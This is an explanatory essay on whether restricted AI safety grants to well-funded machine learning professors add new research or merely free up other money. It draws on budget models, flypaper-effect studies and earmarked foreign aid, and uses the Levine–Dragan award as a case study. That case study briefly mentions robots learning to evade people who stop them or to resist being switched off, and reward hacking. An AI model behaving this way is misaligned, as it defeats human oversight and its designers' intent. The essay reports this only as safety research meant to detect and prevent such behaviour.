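# Do Restricted Safety Grants Change What Well-Funded Machine Learning Professors Do?

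## How safety money reaches a professor's lab

AI safety research is technical work on keeping artificial intelligence systems reliable and under human control, and especially on preventing the most serious harms that more capable systems might cause. Since 2015, a few philanthropic funders have paid senior machine learning professors to do this work, usually through restricted grants, also called earmarks, which can be spent only on safety research. Many of these professors already ran busy labs on money from government agencies and technology companies, and some of their research might already have counted as safety research. If one of them now receives another $300,000 a year for safety, the lab may start a line of research that nobody there had planned, or it may carry on as before.

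### What the money buys

The details here are American and differ elsewhere. The professor who leads a lab, called the principal investigator, applies for its grants, decides how to spend them and supervises the students. A grant rarely pays much of that professor's own salary. Universities commonly guarantee professors nine months of pay and expect research as part of the job. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds a great deal of academic computer science, bases its rules on that arrangement. Iowa State University's *Guidelines for Salary of Senior Personnel Charged to NSF Awards* (2023) reproduce NSF's policy that pay for research during the academic year is part of the regular salary, and that NSF will generally cover no more than two months' salary in any one year.

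The part of a professor's time that a grant pays for is mostly in the summer. *What does a research grant pay for?* (Henley, 2023) describes three NSF grants for software engineering research, which covered between 0.55 and 1 month of salary a year. A professor with money to spare can also get out of teaching by paying for a substitute. But the university already pays for the research hours during term, and the professor decides which project to spend them on.

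Students are a lab's main expense. They do most of the daily work, and the lab has to find money for their stipends, benefits and tuition every year. *Funding*, a chapter of advice for computer science professors from the University of Texas at Austin, gives a sample budget in which $100,000 supports one PhD student for one year. The student's pay and benefits take $52,000, tuition $11,270 and two conference trips $3,981. The remaining $32,749 is overhead, the university's charge for buildings, utilities, libraries and administrators. Texas charges 58.5% of direct costs, excluding tuition and equipment, which is about a third of the whole grant.

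Henley's last grant was divided in much the same way. It totaled $481,112, including $139,022 for overhead and roughly $233,000 for one student over five years. According to *Research Funding @ US Universities* (Duraisamy, 2026), a PhD student at the University of Michigan cost a professor $70,000 a year in 2013 and now costs closer to $110,000. A lab with ten students therefore needs about a million dollars a year before it hires any postdocs (researchers who have finished a PhD and hold temporary posts).

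Labs also need compute, the processing power to train and run models. Henley could budget nothing for equipment because ordinary computers were enough for his field, but a machine learning lab usually can't. Duraisamy lists training large AI models among the costs that could change how universities pay for research. Overhead rules help a little, because universities generally don't charge overhead on equipment. A dollar of hardware therefore costs the lab a dollar, while a dollar of student stipend costs it more than $1.50.

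### Who usually pays

The federal government pays for most computing research at American universities. *Higher education R&D expenditures*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, put spending on this research at $3,956 million in the 2024 fiscal year. Federal agencies supplied $2,597 million (66%), the universities themselves $857 million (22%), businesses $188 million, and nonprofit organisations, the category that includes philanthropic foundations, $110 million (under 3%).

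The business figure may be too low. The survey behind those numbers, the *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, records gifts that pass through a university's own charitable foundation in different rows depending on whether the donor restricted them, so some company gifts may end up under another heading. Industry's share of research funding also varies widely between universities. Duraisamy puts it at 17% for MIT, across all fields. A prominent machine learning lab probably looks more like MIT than like the national average, though we can't tell from the totals whether that is true for any one professor.

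The terms of federal funding depend on the agency. An NSF grant typically requires a yearly report and no product beyond the research. Money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, usually comes as a contract, which requires students to spend time on regular deliverables and the professor to attend meetings. Both are very competitive, and *Funding* puts NSF's acceptance rate at about 25%.

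### Grants and gifts

Foundations tend to call everything they give a "grant", but universities sort outside money into two categories with quite different rules. The first is the sponsored project. According to Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (2022), a sponsored project normally has a detailed statement of work, a schedule, a line-item budget, regular financial reports and a requirement to return unspent money at the end. Stanford also charges its full overhead rate unless it has approved a waiver.

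A gift comes with far fewer obligations. The professor may send the donor a description of planned work, but under Stanford's definition that description is "not intended as a commitment to a specific line of inquiry". The donor gets progress reports and a summary of spending, but no deliverables or formal audit of the accounts.

A gift to a university can be restricted. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) allows a donor to specify the area of work while the university controls how the money is used, regardless of what the donor calls the payment. Stanford likewise agrees to spend a restricted gift as the donor specified, and it needs approval from the donor, or failing that a court, to change the purpose. A professor who receives a gift restricted to AI safety must therefore spend it on that subject, but faces few limits on the choice of project.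 This leaves considerable room because what counts as AI safety is debatable.

The category also changes how much research a given sum can buy. In the Texas example, a student who costs $100,000 on a sponsored grant costs about $63,000 on a gift that is free of overhead, before travel. (Stanford takes a separate infrastructure charge from gifts, so the saving there is smaller.) Professors plan around such differences. When several accounts could cover an expense, *Funding* advises using the most restricted money that expires soonest and saving gifts for last. A grant for one topic can't support a student who works on an unrelated one, but where topics overlap, the professor can choose which account to use. Professors already manage their budgets this way when they receive money earmarked for safety.

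### The early awards

The first open competition for this kind of money came in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had received $10 million from Elon Musk and set aside about $6 million of it for a first round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that 37 teams won awards out of nearly 300 applicants. The winners included lawyers, economists and independent research organisations as well as computer scientists.

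The grants were small, and the rules capped overhead at 15%. The organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) described this as less than the expected cost of one graduate student. An award of that size can hardly support a new researcher by itself, so a professor's lab has to combine it with other money.

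From 2016 Open Philanthropy also made much larger awards directly to the universities of professors it had chosen. The first funded a new center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* and *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describe the next two. The Montreal institute, now called Mila, was Yoshua Bengio's lab, and part of its award went to two colleagues at McGill University. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* covers two gifts for work under Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* dates two more Berkeley grants, for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, to November of that year. Open Philanthropy intended these grants for students working on the robustness and interpretability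 of models. Aleksander Madry's award at MIT was for research on adversarial robustness, the ability of models to keep working when someone tampers with their inputs. Open Philanthropy presented this research as a way to improve AI safety.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Staffing described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute competition, 37 projects | About $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy | Up to 3 years | Varied by project |
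| 2016 | Russell, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Russell and seven other professors at three universities |
| May 2017 | Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 years | About 20% of his research time; about three graduate students |
| July 2017 | Mila and McGill | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $1.6 million for Bengio and co-investigators; $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup |
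| October 2017 | Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 years | About 20% of each professor's time; four graduate students |
| November 2018 | Abbeel and Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 3 years | PhD students and summer undergraduates |
| 2021 | Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | 3 years | None given |

Open Philanthropy's share of this funding is about $14.5 million. Its 2017 awards seem to have paid mainly for students. Liang's award was $334,400 a year. Three students at $100,000 each would cost $300,000, leaving perhaps enough for travel and a little summer salary. Levine and Dragan had about $362,500 a year for four students, or roughly $90,600 per student, and may have had more left over because their awards were gifts. In either case, the award seems to have paid almost nothing for the fifth of a well-known professor's time that came with the students. The professor stated an intention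 to spend that time, and the university was already paying for it.

Open Philanthropy called Mila, in Montreal, "already fairly well-funded" and thought it had limited capacity to use more money. It asked Bengio how much extra he could spend productively on safety research each year, and gave him the full $400,000 he named. Russell also had other grants, including DARPA funding, but Open Philanthropy understood that most of that money was already committed and that he would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding.

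Academic safety work in 2026 draws on the same mix of philanthropy and government. Coefficient Giving followed the early awards with others, such as $2,937,000 to Stanford for a benchmark of AI agents' cybersecurity skills and $775,000 for Dragan's lab. Federal funding has weakened. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on its awards nine days before the fiscal year ended.

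### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy gave three aims for its awards to leading researchers: progress on technical problems, a "pipeline" of younger researchers, and the establishment of AI safety as a recognised field. It stated these aims for Liang's grant and, in slightly different words, for Levine's and Dragan's. The pipeline mattered most in Bengio's case, because many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time in his lab before moving to other universities or to companies. With Russell, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to establish the field. It hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would give safety a secure place within machine learning and lead more researchers to work on it.

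These aims require different changes in a lab. Technical progress requires research that would not have happened without the grant, or at least not as soon or as well. A pipeline requires students who go on to work on safety and would otherwise have done something else, which could happen even if the professor's interests never changed. The third aim requires the least, because a respected professor may raise the subject's standing among colleagues without running any new experiments, by accepting safety money and saying publicly that the subject deserves it.

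When Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the 2015 competition, it thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere. It wrote that "we do not consider this a major concern", partly because it doubted that most would have, and partly because it wanted the competition as a whole to succeed and did not want to discourage talented applicants.

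## What it means for a restricted grant to be fungible

If one of the winning projects in 2015 would have found money elsewhere, Open Philanthropy's contribution freed up that other money rather than making the project happen. Economists call such money fungible. Restricted money is fungible to the degree that it acts like unrestricted money because the recipient moves other funds or effort in response.

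The World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for* illustrates fungibility with a shopper who finds $100 in the street and then buys the groceries they had already planned to buy that day. It would be odd to say the $100 paid for the groceries, because if the money changed anything, it let the shopper buy some extra chocolate. In much the same way, a funder who pays for safety research that a lab was going to do anyway has really paid for whatever the lab could not otherwise have afforded.

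### Added research and misused money

Additionality is the share of a grant that becomes research which would not have happened without it. Calculating it takes two numbers besides the size of the grant, G. The first is S1, the lab's spending on safety research once it has the grant. The other is the baseline, S0, which is what the lab would have spent on work that qualifies as safety research if the funder had never made the grant. Then:

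additionality = (S1 − S0) / G

If safety spending rises by the full amount of the grant, additionality is 100%. It can exceed 100% if the grant attracts other money to safety research.

Nobody observes S0. The obvious substitute is last year's spending, which foreign aid donors often use, according to Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998) in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*. They point out that a recipient's other income can change a great deal from year to year, so last year's budget is a poor guide to what this year's would have been without the aid. A professor's interests change as well. If a professor was already becoming more interested in safety, S0 is higher than last year's spending.

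A safety grant can have low additionality without being misused. A lab misuses the grant if it charges something else to the account, such as a student who works on warehouse robots. Suppose instead that it charges three students who do work on safety, whom it had been paying from an unrestricted gift, and then spends the gift on three robotics students. The lab has spent the whole grant on safety research, its progress reports are accurate, and an auditor would find nothing wrong, but the grant has added no safety research. The professor did not need to relabel anything, since the three students were already doing safety research.

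A grant can also change a professor's research even if some of the money is misspent. For example, a lab could wrongly charge $10,000 of travel to a grant that otherwise started a new line of safety work. An auditor can find the improper charge because the accounts show which fund paid for what, but the accounts can't show what the professor would have done without the grant.

### A model of a lab's budget

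A small model shows how much a restriction can achieve by itself. A lab has a yearly budget B and would spend S0 of it on safety research. A funder then adds G, restricted to safety. In this model, the professor cares how much of each kind of research the lab does, but not which account pays for it, and the lab can move the rest of its budget freely.

If the new money came without a restriction, the lab would have B + G to divide as it liked, and would choose to spend some amount S* on safety. With the restriction, it has to spend at least G on safety, because the grant can't pay for anything else. But as the grant comes in, the lab can take its own money out of safety. It will do so until safety spending has come down to S*, or until it has no money of its own left there to take out. Spending with the grant is therefore whichever is larger:

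S1 = max(G, S*)

The restriction only sets a floor on safety spending. It doesn't affect a lab that would freely choose to spend more than G on safety. A lab that would choose less has to spend exactly G, and economists then say the floor "binds". Feyzioglu and colleagues describe the same effect for a government that buys defense and education and receives aid for education. The aid moves the government's budget line outward, with a kink where the government spends none of its own money on education.

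Now suppose a large lab with a budget of $3.0 million a year receives a grant of $335,000 a year, about the annual value of Percy Liang's award at Stanford. Suppose also that the lab keeps its budget shares constant, so if it spent a tenth of its old budget on safety, it would spend a tenth of any larger budget on safety too.

Suppose the lab already spends $500,000, a sixth of its budget, on qualifying work. If it had $3.335 million to spend freely, it would put a sixth of that, about $556,000, into safety. This is above the floor of $335,000, so the lab spends $556,000. The grant adds about $56,000 of safety research, or 17% of the grant, and the other $279,000 goes to research on other subjects.

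A lab that starts with only $100,000 of qualifying work, a thirtieth of its budget, would freely choose to spend about $111,000. The floor binds, so the lab has to spend $335,000. The grant therefore adds $235,000 to safety spending, or 70% of its value. The other $100,000 replaces money the lab was already spending on safety, which it can now use elsewhere.

The same calculation for other starting points gives:

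| Safety spending without the grant | Free choice with the extra money (S*) | Spending with the restricted grant (S1) | Research added | Additionality | Part of the addition due to the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $335,000 | $335,000 | 100% | $335,000 |
| $100,000 | $111,000 | $335,000 | $235,000 | 70% | $224,000 |
| $300,000 | $333,500 | $335,000 | $35,000 | 10% | $1,500 |
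| $500,000 | $556,000 | $556,000 | $56,000 | 17% | $0 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,112,000 | $1,112,000 | $112,000 | 33% | $0 |

Additionality is lowest, at about 10%, for a lab whose existing safety work is nearly as large as the grant. It rises again for labs with more safety work, because they spend a larger share of any new money on safety even without a restriction. A lab that devotes a third of its budget to safety will devote a third of any new money to it, so an unrestricted gift would add just as much safety work.

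The restriction therefore matters most in labs that do little safety research. These may also be the labs where the professor is least interested in the subject and least skilled at it. A funder choosing between the two labs above would get $235,000 of added safety work from one and $56,000 from the other. Funding the more experienced lab is the better choice only if a dollar of work there is worth over four times as much. That could be true, since a few research projects can matter far more than the rest. But a professor may be doing little safety work only because nobody has offered to pay for it, and someone who has spent years on the reliability of ordinary models might be good at it from the start.

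The figure of 17% also depends heavily on the assumption that shares stay constant. For a lab above the floor, the grant's effect depends on the share of the next dollar that the lab would spend on safety, which could differ a lot from safety's share of its existing budget. A professor who has covered every other priority and wants to do more on safety might put 60 cents of an unrestricted dollar into it, and the grant would then increase safety spending by 60% of its value. Some projects also need a large sum before they can start. Russell's center at Berkeley seems to have been one of them, and a model in which every activity grows by a few percent a year can't represent such projects.

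Additionality and fungibility are related, but they don't simply add up to 100%. Feyzioglu and colleagues define fungibility, φ, as the fraction of the earmarked money that the recipient can treat as if it carried no restriction. Let β be the share of a free dollar that the recipient would spend on the earmarked purpose. Then:

additionality = (1 − φ) + φβ

The non-fungible part of the grant goes entirely to its purpose, and the fungible part goes there at the recipient's usual rate. For the lab that starts with $500,000, φ is 1, so the grant is completely fungible, but 17% of it still adds to safety spending. For the lab that starts with $100,000, φ is about 0.31. In a lab that does only safety research, β is 1 and every new dollar goes to safety with or without a restriction, so the funder has no reason to care about fungibility.

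### The flypaper effect

The model treats all of a lab's money as one pool. Economists have been testing a similar assumption since the late 1960s, using grants from central governments to states and towns. In theory, giving a state an unconditional federal dollar is about the same as raising its residents' income by a dollar, because the state can cut taxes and let them keep the money. Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, put the predicted rise in state spending at 5 to 10 cents per dollar for most states. Many studies found a much larger rise, some close to the whole dollar.

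A later review, also titled *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008), reports a similar contrast. In the early studies, an extra dollar of personal income raised government spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raised it by 30 cents to a full dollar. The economist Arthur Okun named it the flypaper effect because the money seemed to stick where it hit. Inman counted more than 3,500 papers on the subject.

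Most of these grants had no designated purpose, so "sticking" here means that the money stayed in the government's budget instead of reaching taxpayers. A funder of safety research needs its money to stick to one subject within a lab's budget, which is a harder condition to meet.

Some of the apparent effect of grants on spending comes from how governments choose whom to fund. If grants go to the places that value a service most, those places would spend heavily on it even without the grants. Inman describes Brian Knight's study of American highway grants, where a simple comparison showed that state highway spending rose by a dollar for every dollar of aid. Knight then isolated the differences in aid that came from the seniority and party of a state's legislators, which have little to do with its need for roads. The full-dollar effect disappeared, though a smaller one may have remained. Anyone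 who studies safety grants faces the same problem, because funders look for professors who already care about safety.

Changes in aid that the recipients did not bring about give better evidence. Inman reviews four studies of this kind:

- Nora Gordon used the jumps in federal education aid that followed new census counts. School districts spent the full dollar in the first year, but after three years most of the new aid had gone back to residents as lower local taxes.
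- Helen Ladd studied the windfall that states received from the 1986 federal tax reform. They spent 40 cents of each dollar, against 3 cents from a dollar of extra income.
- Monica Singhal looked at the money that states won in a legal settlement with tobacco companies. They put 20 cents of each dollar into tobacco control, a purpose on which they spent almost nothing out of extra income.
- Matz Dahlberg and colleagues compared Swedish towns just above and just below a cutoff for extra aid. Towns above it spent the whole dollar and gave no tax relief.

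Singhal's result is the closest comparison to a safety grant, because it concerns spending on one purpose within a budget. The source of the money seems to have affected how states spent it, but four-fifths of each dollar still went to other purposes.

More recent work mostly confirms the effect. Lago, Lago-Peñas and Martinez-Vazquez (2024), in *On the effects of intergovernmental grants*, report that it faded in several early studies that corrected for how recipients were chosen, then reappeared in later ones, though it was often smaller. Two of the American school studies they cover found that districts spent between 50 and 65 cents of each dollar of aid. The newest studies, which use cutoffs in the aid formulas of Italy, the Netherlands and Germany, estimate spending at close to a full dollar.

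It is less clear how long the flypaper effect lasts. In *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets to Revenue Shocks*, Helm and Stuhler (2024) studied German towns whose revenue changed when their population counts were revised. Spending adapted to a gain within five years, but taxes took more than a decade to respond. In a shorter study, money that later reached taxpayers would therefore have appeared to stay in town budgets, and Helm and Stuhler suggest that the flypaper effect may occur only in the short run. Most of the early safety awards ran for three or four years. A single award could end before a professor had rearranged much, while a lab that expects repeated renewals has time to plan around the money.

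Whether any of this applies to a lab depends on why governments spend grants instead of returning the money to voters. Inman thinks the most promising explanation is political. Voters can't write a complete contract with the officials they elect, so officials can keep money that voters would rather have back, probably more easily in a large government. In New York, school districts with more than 20,000 students spent all of their extra aid, while smaller districts treated aid about the same as local income. A lab is even smaller, and the professor who chooses the research also controls the accounts. If Inman is right, labs should show little flypaper effect.

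Awards that several professors share may be an exception. The World Bank notes that a government is made up of competing interests, and that money may stay where it was assigned because no one can reallocate it. The same could be true of the award that Open Philanthropy divided between Mila and McGill, since a professor at one can't easily reassign a colleague's share at the other.

Restricted money can also fail to be fungible when one person makes all the decisions. *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2009) studied an American company that matched its employees' retirement contributions. At first the company chose how to invest the match, and employees ignored it when they invested their own contributions. They could have offset the company's choice but did not, so the restriction changed their overall portfolios. After a rule change, employees chose both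 investments at the same time and began to treat the two as one portfolio.

A professor who plans each award separately is like the employees before the rule change, so a restricted grant in that lab would probably add more than the model predicts. But computer science professors have reason to look at all their accounts together. The University of Texas advises spending the most restricted money first, which makes sense only for someone who compares accounts.

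### Earmarked foreign aid

Foreign aid is a closer match, because donors often give it for a named purpose. Feyzioglu and colleagues used yearly data from 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990 to estimate, for each sector, how government spending changed when the country received another dollar of cheap loans for that sector. They controlled for the rest of the budget, national income and conditions such as infant mortality.

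The results differed widely by sector. A dollar lent for transport and communications raised spending there by 92 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar. A dollar for energy raised energy spending by 36 cents. For agriculture the estimate was slightly below zero, so governments appear to have withdrawn about as much of their own money as they borrowed. The paper also classes education loans as fungible, but this is less certain, because it holds in one version of the analysis while in others the estimates are too imprecise to rule anything out. There was no sign of the money ending up in military budgets, which is a common fear about aid.

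The result also depended heavily on which countries were included. A dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents in the group of 14, but by only 33 cents in a larger group of 38, where the rest went to lower taxes.

Feyzioglu and colleagues are unsure why the transport money stayed in transport, but they offer two possible reasons. Transport lenders often required the government to pay part of the cost. Transport projects are also large and indivisible, which leaves a government little room to reduce its own contribution. Among the early safety awards, Russell's center looks most like such a project, and an award that pays for three more students in a busy lab looks least like one.

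A World Bank project to repair 5,000 kilometers of rural roads in Vietnam, described in the Bank's *Funding what the donor intended*, allows a more detailed test. If aid were fully fungible, local authorities would have moved their own road money elsewhere, and the project areas would have repaired hardly any more road than other places. Van de Walle and Mu (2007), in *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid*, compared changes in project communities with changes in similar communities outside the project. The project areas repaired fewer extra kilometers than the World Bank had intended, but they also built more new roads. The World Bank reports no effect on other types of infrastructure. So the money largely stayed in roads, though some of it moved from repair to construction.

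The result depends on how well the comparison is done. Van de Walle and Cratty, in *Do Donors Get What They Paid For*, also examined World Bank road aid in Vietnam. A simple before-and-after comparison of project and non-project areas suggested that the aid added almost nothing. Once they controlled better for where the projects had gone, only about a third of the aid appeared to have displaced other money. With Knight's highway grants, the same kind of correction made the aid look less effective, so a funder can't assume which way a naive comparison errs.

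Wagstaff (2008), in *Fungibility and the Impact of Development Assistance*, studied a similar case in Vietnam, where a donor had aimed a health project at selected provinces. The World Bank reports that the money stayed in health care, but that the health ministry had announced from the start that it would shift its own funds toward the other provinces.

Other aid research points to less fungibility than the early studies found. Donors spend some aid directly, without passing it through the recipient government's budget. If researchers count that aid as received but then look for it in the government's accounts, it will seem to have been diverted to other uses. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) separates aid that goes through the budget from aid that doesn't, for education and health. It finds that technical cooperation, which is mainly expert help and training, displaced little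 or none of the recipients' own spending.

In the two Vietnamese cases, earmarked money tended to stay in its broad sector but move around within it. This offers a safety funder only limited reassurance, because safety and other machine learning are probably more like road repair and road building than like roads and schools. The same professor decides on both, and a student can often move between them with the same tools and training.

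### What the model leaves out

Labs are short of supervision time as well as money. A grant can pay for another student, but it doesn't give the professor more time to supervise. Suppose the lab that starts with $100,000 of safety work already has as many students as its professor can supervise. In the budget model, the grant adds $235,000 of safety research and leaves another $100,000 for everything else, so no other project has to shrink. But because the professor's supervision time is fixed, adding three safety students means either having three fewer students on other projects or giving every student less attention.

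If the professor whose lab starts with $500,000 has a full schedule, they have $279,000 of freed money but no time to supervise the students it could pay for. The lab may buy computing power, hire a postdoc who needs less supervision, or save the money for a year with less funding. In all these cases, dollars are an unreliable measure of research. An extra $56,000 of safety spending could come with much of the professor's thought or none, and what it takes to redirect that thought is separate from the cost of the student.

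The model also assumes that the lab can move its other money freely, though much of it comes with restrictions too. If a federal grant already pays for safety research, the professor can't spend that grant on robotics just because a foundation has offered to pay for safety as well. Let L be the part of the lab's existing safety spending that other funders have tied to that purpose. The lab must then spend at least G + L on safety, and the formula becomes:

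S1 = max(G + L, S*)

If other funders already restrict all $500,000 of a lab's existing safety spending to safety work, the lab must spend at least $835,000 on safety after the new grant, so the grant adds its full $335,000. If they restrict $400,000, the grant adds $235,000, or 70%. If they restrict less than about $221,000, the lab still has enough unrestricted money to adjust its spending, and additionality stays at 17%. The model's lowest figures therefore apply to labs that pay for their safety work with gifts and other flexible funds, so how a lab currently pays for its safety research may matter as much to a funder as how much it does.

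Such restrictions last only as long as the awards that impose them. When the federal grant runs out, the professor can write the next proposal about something other than safety, because a foundation is now paying for the safety work.

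## Relabeling existing projects as safety research

The budget model assumes that everyone agrees on which of a lab's projects count as safety research. In reality the professor has some say in this. Relabeling means describing work that the lab already has planned or under way as safety research, so that it qualifies for a grant. The argument that restricted grants encourage relabeling has three premises and a conclusion:

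1. The word "safety" covers topics that machine learning labs already study.
2. The professor writes the proposal, and so decides how to describe the work.
3. The funder can't see what the lab would do without the grant.
4. Therefore the cheapest way to qualify is to redescribe existing plans.

The first premise is easy to support. Adversarial robustness was already a popular subject in machine learning when Open Philanthropy paid David Wagner of Berkeley to study it "as a means to improve AI safety". The award that Good Ventures lists for Abbeel and Tamar covered imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) includes both in its description of Abbeel's usual research. An award for Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, was broader, and Open Philanthropy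 said his students could work on robustness, on learning and combining people's values, and on "other areas of machine learning".

The second premise holds for almost any research grant, but the third is only partly true. Open Philanthropy had two technical advisors review Liang's proposal, and it planned detailed updates every six months and informal conversations about once a month. A funder that attentive would probably notice if a lab did no safety research at all, but it still wouldn't know what the lab would have done without the money.

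The conclusion is about which option is easiest, and professors don't always choose that one. Those who want to study safety have no need to disguise other work as safety research, but those who would rather work on something else do have an incentive to.

In the budget model, relabeling raises the baseline. Without relabeling, a lab that spends $100,000 a year on safety and receives a $335,000 grant has to add $235,000 of safety research. If the professor can present another $200,000 of existing projects as safety research, the lab has $300,000 of qualifying work before the grant arrives and needs to add only $35,000. Additionality falls from 70% to 10%, and even some of that $35,000 may go to the relabeled projects.

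### A new title, a new motivation or a new question

The harm depends on how much of the project changes along with its label. A lab training a robot arm to pick up household objects could change only its paper's title, from "robotic grasping" to "safe robotic grasping". It could also rewrite the introduction to explain that an unreliable robot might hurt someone, but still run the experiments it had always planned and report the same success rates.

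Or the lab could change its research question. It might reward the arm only for lifting things, give it something fragile, and count how often it breaks the object to get a better grip. The robot, software and students could all stay the same, but the lab would learn something it couldn't have learned from its original experiments.

One test for relabeling is whether the experiments the lab had already planned would answer the proposal's question. If so, the proposal adds only a new title or motivation. Otherwise, the work is more than relabeling, though the lab might eventually have studied the new question without the grant.

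### What Levine and Dragan proposed

The 2017 award to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan is a good test case because their proposal lists the earlier papers it builds on. *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* proposed to study what robots do when people give them badly specified objectives. Researchers had mostly studied this problem in theory, and the two professors wanted to see its first signs in real machines.

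| Part of the plan | Earlier work it drew on | What the plan added |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that keep learning from their own experience | Levine's work on large-scale grasping, video prediction and collision avoidance | Tasks with deliberately flawed objectives, and long open-ended trials |
| Human oversight | Dragan's theoretical analysis of whether a robot would let someone switch it off | People physically stopping or guiding a robot, to see if it learns to evade them |
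| Ways to reduce the problem | Levine's work since 2010 on inferring goals from behavior, and Dragan's on the side effects of flawed objectives | Tests on real robots, some with human users |

Dragan had already published on AI safety, so she had no need to relabel that work, although the grant could still replace other money that paid for it. Levine's eight listed papers were about getting robots to learn, and none has AI safety in its title, so relabeling is a more natural worry with him.

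Part of the proposal redescribes an old result. In Levine's grasping experiment, the robot had developed an overwhelming preference for rubber erasers because it had found a good way to pick them up early in the experiment. Levine and Dragan cite this as an example of how a robot that chooses its own experience can end up with biased data. But they also planned to study such biases systematically. And the question of whether a robot learns to dodge a person who keeps stopping it was new, at least on paper, because more grasping research of the old kind wouldn't have answered it.

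The overlap with earlier work doesn't prove relabeling. Studying how continuously learning robots misbehave requires building some first, which Levine's lab knew how to do. Applicants also cite their own papers to show they can do the work, and a funder would have more reason to worry about an applicant with none. But the new experiments were only plans, and Open Philanthropy left both professors free to change their focus during the grant.

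Some of the later research did take up the new questions. By 2017 Dragan's lab had a method that let a robot arm infer what a person wanted from how they pushed it. The method assumed that the robot could represent the person's goal. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) dropped that assumption for physical corrections, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to demonstrations.

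In one example, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. An ordinary learning method would choose the available goal that best fits the push. The new method also estimates how well each goal explains the push, and if none explains it well, the robot has little confidence in any of them. The lab was still studying people who push robots, but its research question had changed from which goal the person had to whether the robot could represent that goal at all.

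It is harder to say whether the 2017 award caused the change. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2018 paper, and Open Philanthropy's share may have come from its earlier grant to Russell's center, where Dragan was also an investigator. The Office of Naval Research paid for part of a related paper, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), and NSF and several military research offices supported another, *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), which Dragan's lab wrote with a group in Texas. Her lab could probably have studied misspecified objectives without Open Philanthropy's money, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

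Levine and Dragan also returned to the problem together in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), written with researchers at DeepMind. The paper tested a way to catch reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The method greatly reduced the share of bad outcomes that the system mistook for good ones. But the experiments used a simple navigation task and simulated users, while the 2017 plan had called for real robots. The two professors also continued to pursue their other shared interests. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), about software that helps people fly drones, came out four months after the award and was funded by NSF, the Air Force and others.

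Outsiders can easily misjudge a grant by looking at the wrong papers. *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?* (defun, 2024) criticized Open Philanthropy's funding of Neil Thompson's lab at MIT because two papers seemed irrelevant to catastrophic risk. Peter Slattery, who has worked with the lab, replied that Open Philanthropy had funded neither paper, and that much of the work it did fund might not have started or come out yet. He also denied that these were safety grants, since their stated subject was trends in AI and computing. But defun thought the label was fair because the money came from Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI.

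### Why funders left the agenda open

Open Philanthropy could have made relabeling harder by agreeing on specific experiments in advance, but for several awards it deliberately did not. It asked Liang to describe problems "he currently plans to work on", which is close to asking what he would have worked on without the grant. Liang listed four topics, including adversarial attacks and models that can estimate their own uncertainty, and expected to start with some of them. He may have formed some of these plans during the application, since he had a $25,000 planning grant to take part in it.

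Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which of these problems mattered most, and its two advisors disagreed with each other. It chose to leave his options open and keep talking. Its program officer, Daniel Dewey, had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him it was likely to be useful. A fixed agenda would have put the funder's guesses ahead of Liang's expert judgment. Bengio's award also left the agenda open.

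This freedom makes relabeling easier, because any project on the listed topics meets the terms, including one that the lab began the year before. But it also lets a professor drop an idea that isn't working for a better one, which could be valuable over four years in machine learning. Whether to allow it depends mainly on whether the professor shares the funder's aims. Open Philanthropy was "highly confident" that Liang did. If it was right, he had little reason to pass off other work as safety research, though he was also more likely to have done some safety research without the grant. If a professor doesn't share the funder's aims, a grant with an open agenda on broad topics is close to an unrestricted gift.

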